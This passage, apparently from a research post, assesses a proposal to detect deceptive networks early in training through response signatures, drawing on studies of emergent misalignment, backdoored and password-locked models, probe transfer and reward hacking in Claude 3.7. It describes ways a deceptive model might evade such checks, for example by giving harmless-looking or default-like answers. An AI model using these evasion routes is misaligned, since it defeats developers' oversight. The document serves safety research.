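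A sufficiently capable model might recognise the check and give harmless-looking answers. JDP replies that developers would run the check before the model could do this. But deception also requires some capability, because a deceptive network must have a model of its own training objective. If it acquires that knowledge late in training, an early check will find no deception because there is none yet.

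*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes a network that first learns an objective that only roughly matches the intended one. As its knowledge of the world grows, the network becomes able to raise its training score through deception, and it keeps the flawed objective. An early check could catch this only by recognising the flawed objective and predicting what it would lead to. Even if the network settled into a basin early, that would not be enough to make the prediction possible, because honest and deceptive versions of a network can have equally low loss on familiar data.

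Deception could also arise early in training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network could learn about its training objective in small steps, each of which improves its score, so even a modest network might acquire the necessary knowledge. Alternatively, a network could infer its situation from information in its inputs, such as data about current AI technology. The first route would leave more time for a check than the second, but nobody knows which is more likely.

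JDP also argues that simple evasion would fail, because all material is unfamiliar at the start of training, and a network that avoided giving its best guess on unfamiliar inputs would do badly. This argument is convincing for readable text on a new subject, but much less so for random tokens. Training never includes such tokens, so it does not directly penalize evasive answers to them. The same is true of Reizinger and colleagues' rule-breaking prompts. JDP suggests using gibberish from a Markov chain, a simple program that chooses each word according to which words usually follow the previous ones. This gibberish falls somewhere between readable text and random tokens.

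For more sophisticated evasion, a network would have to imitate the responses of a differently trained version of itself, down to subtle statistical patterns. JDP reasonably considers this difficult for a weak model. But a bad network could pass without imitating anything if its responses happened to resemble those of good networks. That could easily happen with noise inputs, because networks trained on the same data often respond to noise with similar default outputs.

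### How early does the final strategy show?

Experiments suggest that an early check can predict the final strategy of some networks but not others. In Juneja and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, networks near the centre of a cluster stayed there, but some near the edge changed clusters. Many of the one-layer parentheses networks seemed to follow the first-symbol rule before they switched to counting, so an earlier check would have identified a rule they didn't end up using.

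A signal can also be clearer early in training than late. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) compared the variation in the languages that networks developed for a task with the networks' performance on unfamiliar inputs. The relationship was closer to linear after 100 passes through the data than after 500. From measurements at the end of training alone, the two would have seemed unrelated.

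Some misbehaviour appears soon after training on harmful examples begins. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave on other subjects too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested a model deliberately misaligned in this way at four points in a single pass through the fine-tuning data. The model was a control, in which the researchers had blocked a random part of the activations. The share of misaligned answers was 30.1% after a quarter of the pass and 27.5% at the end. A check at the first point would have caught the problem, but the misbehaviour was not hidden, and ordinary questions were enough to reveal it.

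### Finding an example to compare with

Developers can't look for a bad strategy's signature until they have a model that they know follows that strategy. One commenter on janus's post doubted that such a model would be easy to get, because it would have to be capable enough to be a deceptive mesa-optimizer but not capable enough to be dangerous, and the gap between those two levels might be small. Another commenter asked how anyone could tell which basins were good if no dangerous model had ever been trained. Someone replied to the first commenter that the plan might fail in this way, but that trying it would be informative whatever the outcome.

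Researchers can create examples deliberately. Anthropic describes a collection of 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, including models with backdoors, models that answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password, and models that encourage unhealthy dependence. Most share a base model, Llama 3.3 70B, which makes their behaviours easier to compare, but a signature learned from them might work only for models built on that base. As with backdoor detectors, success on planted behaviours would not show that a test can recognise strategies that arise in ordinary training.

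Different misaligned models can resemble each other in at least one respect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material, which gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts on other subjects. For pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, it measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one.

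| Model | Average shift, 50 original pairs | Pairs with a positive shift | Average shift, 10 new pairs | Pairs with a positive shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.448 | 50 of 50 | 0.290 | 9 of 10 |
| Financial | 0.470 | 50 of 50 | 0.296 | 9 of 10 |
| Sports | 0.412 | 49 of 50 | 0.290 | 9 of 10 |

The answers all came from the medical model, but they revealed the change in the other two models just as well. JDP's plan needs this kind of shared signature. However, the answers were readable and openly misaligned, so the test measured the bad behaviour itself rather than a trace of it in responses to noise. The figures also don't show how a harmless fine-tuned model would score.

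Deceptive networks may have less in common. A commenter on janus's post expected mesa-optimizers to take very different forms and asked how often training would produce one with an unknown signature. JDP's answer assumes that a problem can be solved in only a limited number of ways. The parentheses networks give this some support because many clustered around three rules, but many others followed no simple rule. Their task was also far simpler than those given to large language models.

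A check for known bad signatures alone will miss every new kind of bad model. Developers could instead accept only known good signatures, but they would reject harmless models with unusual strategies. Xu and colleagues' backdoor detector also became unreliable when they trained it only on clean networks.

A signature may also be specific to one task. Li and colleagues, who trained the parentheses networks, also studied 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "The unicorn that can sing will dance", the first rule gives "Can the unicorn that sing will dance?" and the second correctly gives "Will the unicorn that can sing dance?" Attention heads that concentrated on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which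 models would follow the second rule on unfamiliar ones. So internal signs of a structural rule appeared in both tasks, but the researchers had to look for a different attention pattern in each.

### From a small model to a large one

JDP's plan depends on a signature from a small model still working in a much larger one. Nobody seems to have tested this for signatures based on responses to unfamiliar inputs. The closest evidence comes from methods that use models' internals.

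*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) presents a method for using a circuit found in one model to predict the corresponding circuit in another. A circuit is the set of parts of a network that matter most for a particular task. The method worked best within the Llama 3 family, particularly between models of similar size, where it often recovered much of what a direct search of the second model found. It worked less well in the Qwen 2.5 family, especially when the models differed greatly in size. Predicting from a larger model to a smaller one was often easier than predicting from a smaller model to a larger one, which is what JDP's plan requires.

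*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tests whether a linear probe trained on one model works on another. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations to detect, for example, untruthful or unsafe content. The researchers match the two models' activations using unlabeled neutral text, then apply the first model's probe to the second. A better match between the activations did not mean that the probe worked better. Developers who wanted to transfer a signature this way would therefore have to test the signature itself in the larger model, which requires a larger model already known to have the dangerous strategy.

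*Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) trained classifiers to infer a network's learning rule (the procedure for updating its weights) from statistics of its weights and activations. The classifiers did almost as well on architectures they hadn't been trained on. But a learning rule affects every update, so its traces may be much easier to find than those of a generalization strategy.

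A strategy may also be missing from small models. None of the one-layer parentheses networks learned the nested rule, so signatures collected from those networks would not have included one for it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that results across seeds can split abruptly into two groups once models reach a certain capacity. Below that capacity, training with more seeds would not produce an example of the second group.

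Their results also offer some hope for JDP's plan. The split appeared in models much smaller than those in which most seeds acquired the new ability. If dangerous strategies emerge in the same way, developers who trained many medium-sized models might find a rare early example. However, Zhao and colleagues studied skills such as handling longer inputs and following grammatical rules, not deception.

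JDP expects few fundamentally new strategies in larger models, but a commenter posted notes under the proposal that treat this as an open question. Basins might remain stable or merge as models grow. The kind of reasoning needed for deception might also appear only in models much larger than any examined so far. If basins merge completely, a signature may be easier to transfer, but a new seed will no longer lead to a different strategy.

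### Seed or training set-up?

Restarting with a new seed helps only if the seed affects whether a run goes wrong. A commenter on janus's post suggested that the outcome might depend almost entirely on other aspects of training. In that case, every restart would produce the same kind of model.

Changing the training data can change a model's behaviour without relying on the seed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about aligned AI reduced it.

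Seeds matter too, at least in some kinds of training. *Why2Speak* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and measured how much the model's behaviour depended on its written reasoning. Across three seeds, the measure was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 with a reward for accuracy, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 with a reward for faithful reasoning. The results varied more between seeds than between the two rewards, and with the accuracy reward the effect even changed direction.

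Pretraining seems more consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues found very similar training dynamics across seeds in models with 14 to 410 million parameters, apart from a few outlier runs. Restarting would work very well if dangerous strategies were similarly rare, but it might never help if they were the usual outcome. No experiment has measured how often deception arises across seeds in large-scale training, because nobody has a set-up known to produce it without deliberate effort.

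Restarting training could also keep leading to the same basin. One commenter mentioned Ridge Rider, a method for steering training towards different solutions, but worried about how much compute it would need.

### Restarting until a run passes

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that the risk of ending up with a model that fools a check depends on how developers use the check. Suppose that 90% of models are misaligned, and that the check passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers train a model to pass, it may learn to hide its misalignment, and the chance that it is aligned may stay at 10%. If they instead keep the check out of training, discard any model that fails, and train new models until one passes, the chance that the passing model is aligned is 50%.

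This supports JDP's claim that a one-off check is safer than one that a model learns from. It doesn't make the check reliable enough, though. Let r be the share of runs with a bad strategy, b the share of bad runs that pass and g the share of good runs that pass. Among the runs that pass, the share of bad ones is

rb / (rb + (1 − r)g).

The table applies this to a fairly good check, which passes 95% of good runs and 5% of bad ones.

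| Bad runs among all runs | Bad runs among accepted runs | Average number of runs until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 5% | 2 |
| 90% | 32% | 7 |
| 99% | 84% | 17 |

The check works well if half of all runs are bad, but if 99% are bad, most of the runs that pass are bad too. For only 5% of passing runs to be bad in that case, the check could pass only about one bad run in 2,000. Nobody has measured any signature of a naturally arising strategy with that precision.

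Early checks do make restarts cheaper. If developers run the check after a tenth of training, an average of 17 attempts takes about as much training as 2.6 full runs. The post *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes the related point that what developers leave out of training affects both their ability to measure alignment and how expensive it is to retrain.

The calculation assumes that developers know how common bad runs are. They would actually have to guess, and should update their guess as they see the results of the check. Suppose they think it equally likely that their set-up produces 10% or 99% bad runs. If the first run passes, the chance that it is bad is about 6%. If three runs fail and the fourth passes, the chance that the fourth is bad is about 80%, because the failures suggest that nearly all runs are bad. Developers should therefore trust a pass after three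 failures far less than a pass on the first run. After several failures, they would do better to change the training set-up than to try another seed.

That is closer to the approach in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). Developers would run several different alignment tests at various points during fine-tuning. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier version of the model, change the training and try again. This doesn't rely on the seed, but a change that makes the warning sign disappear might leave the underlying problem in place. Anthropic considers it plausible that developers with a full set of excellent tests could repeat the process thousands of times without weakening the tests much, but that with only two or three tests, even a handful of attempts could lead to failure. It also expects the approach to become unreliable for models that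 reason much better than humans.

Anthropic reports that tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, and that changes to the fine-tuning partly corrected it. Developers can therefore catch some unwanted strategies before training ends, although Anthropic tested the model on programming tasks, not on noise.
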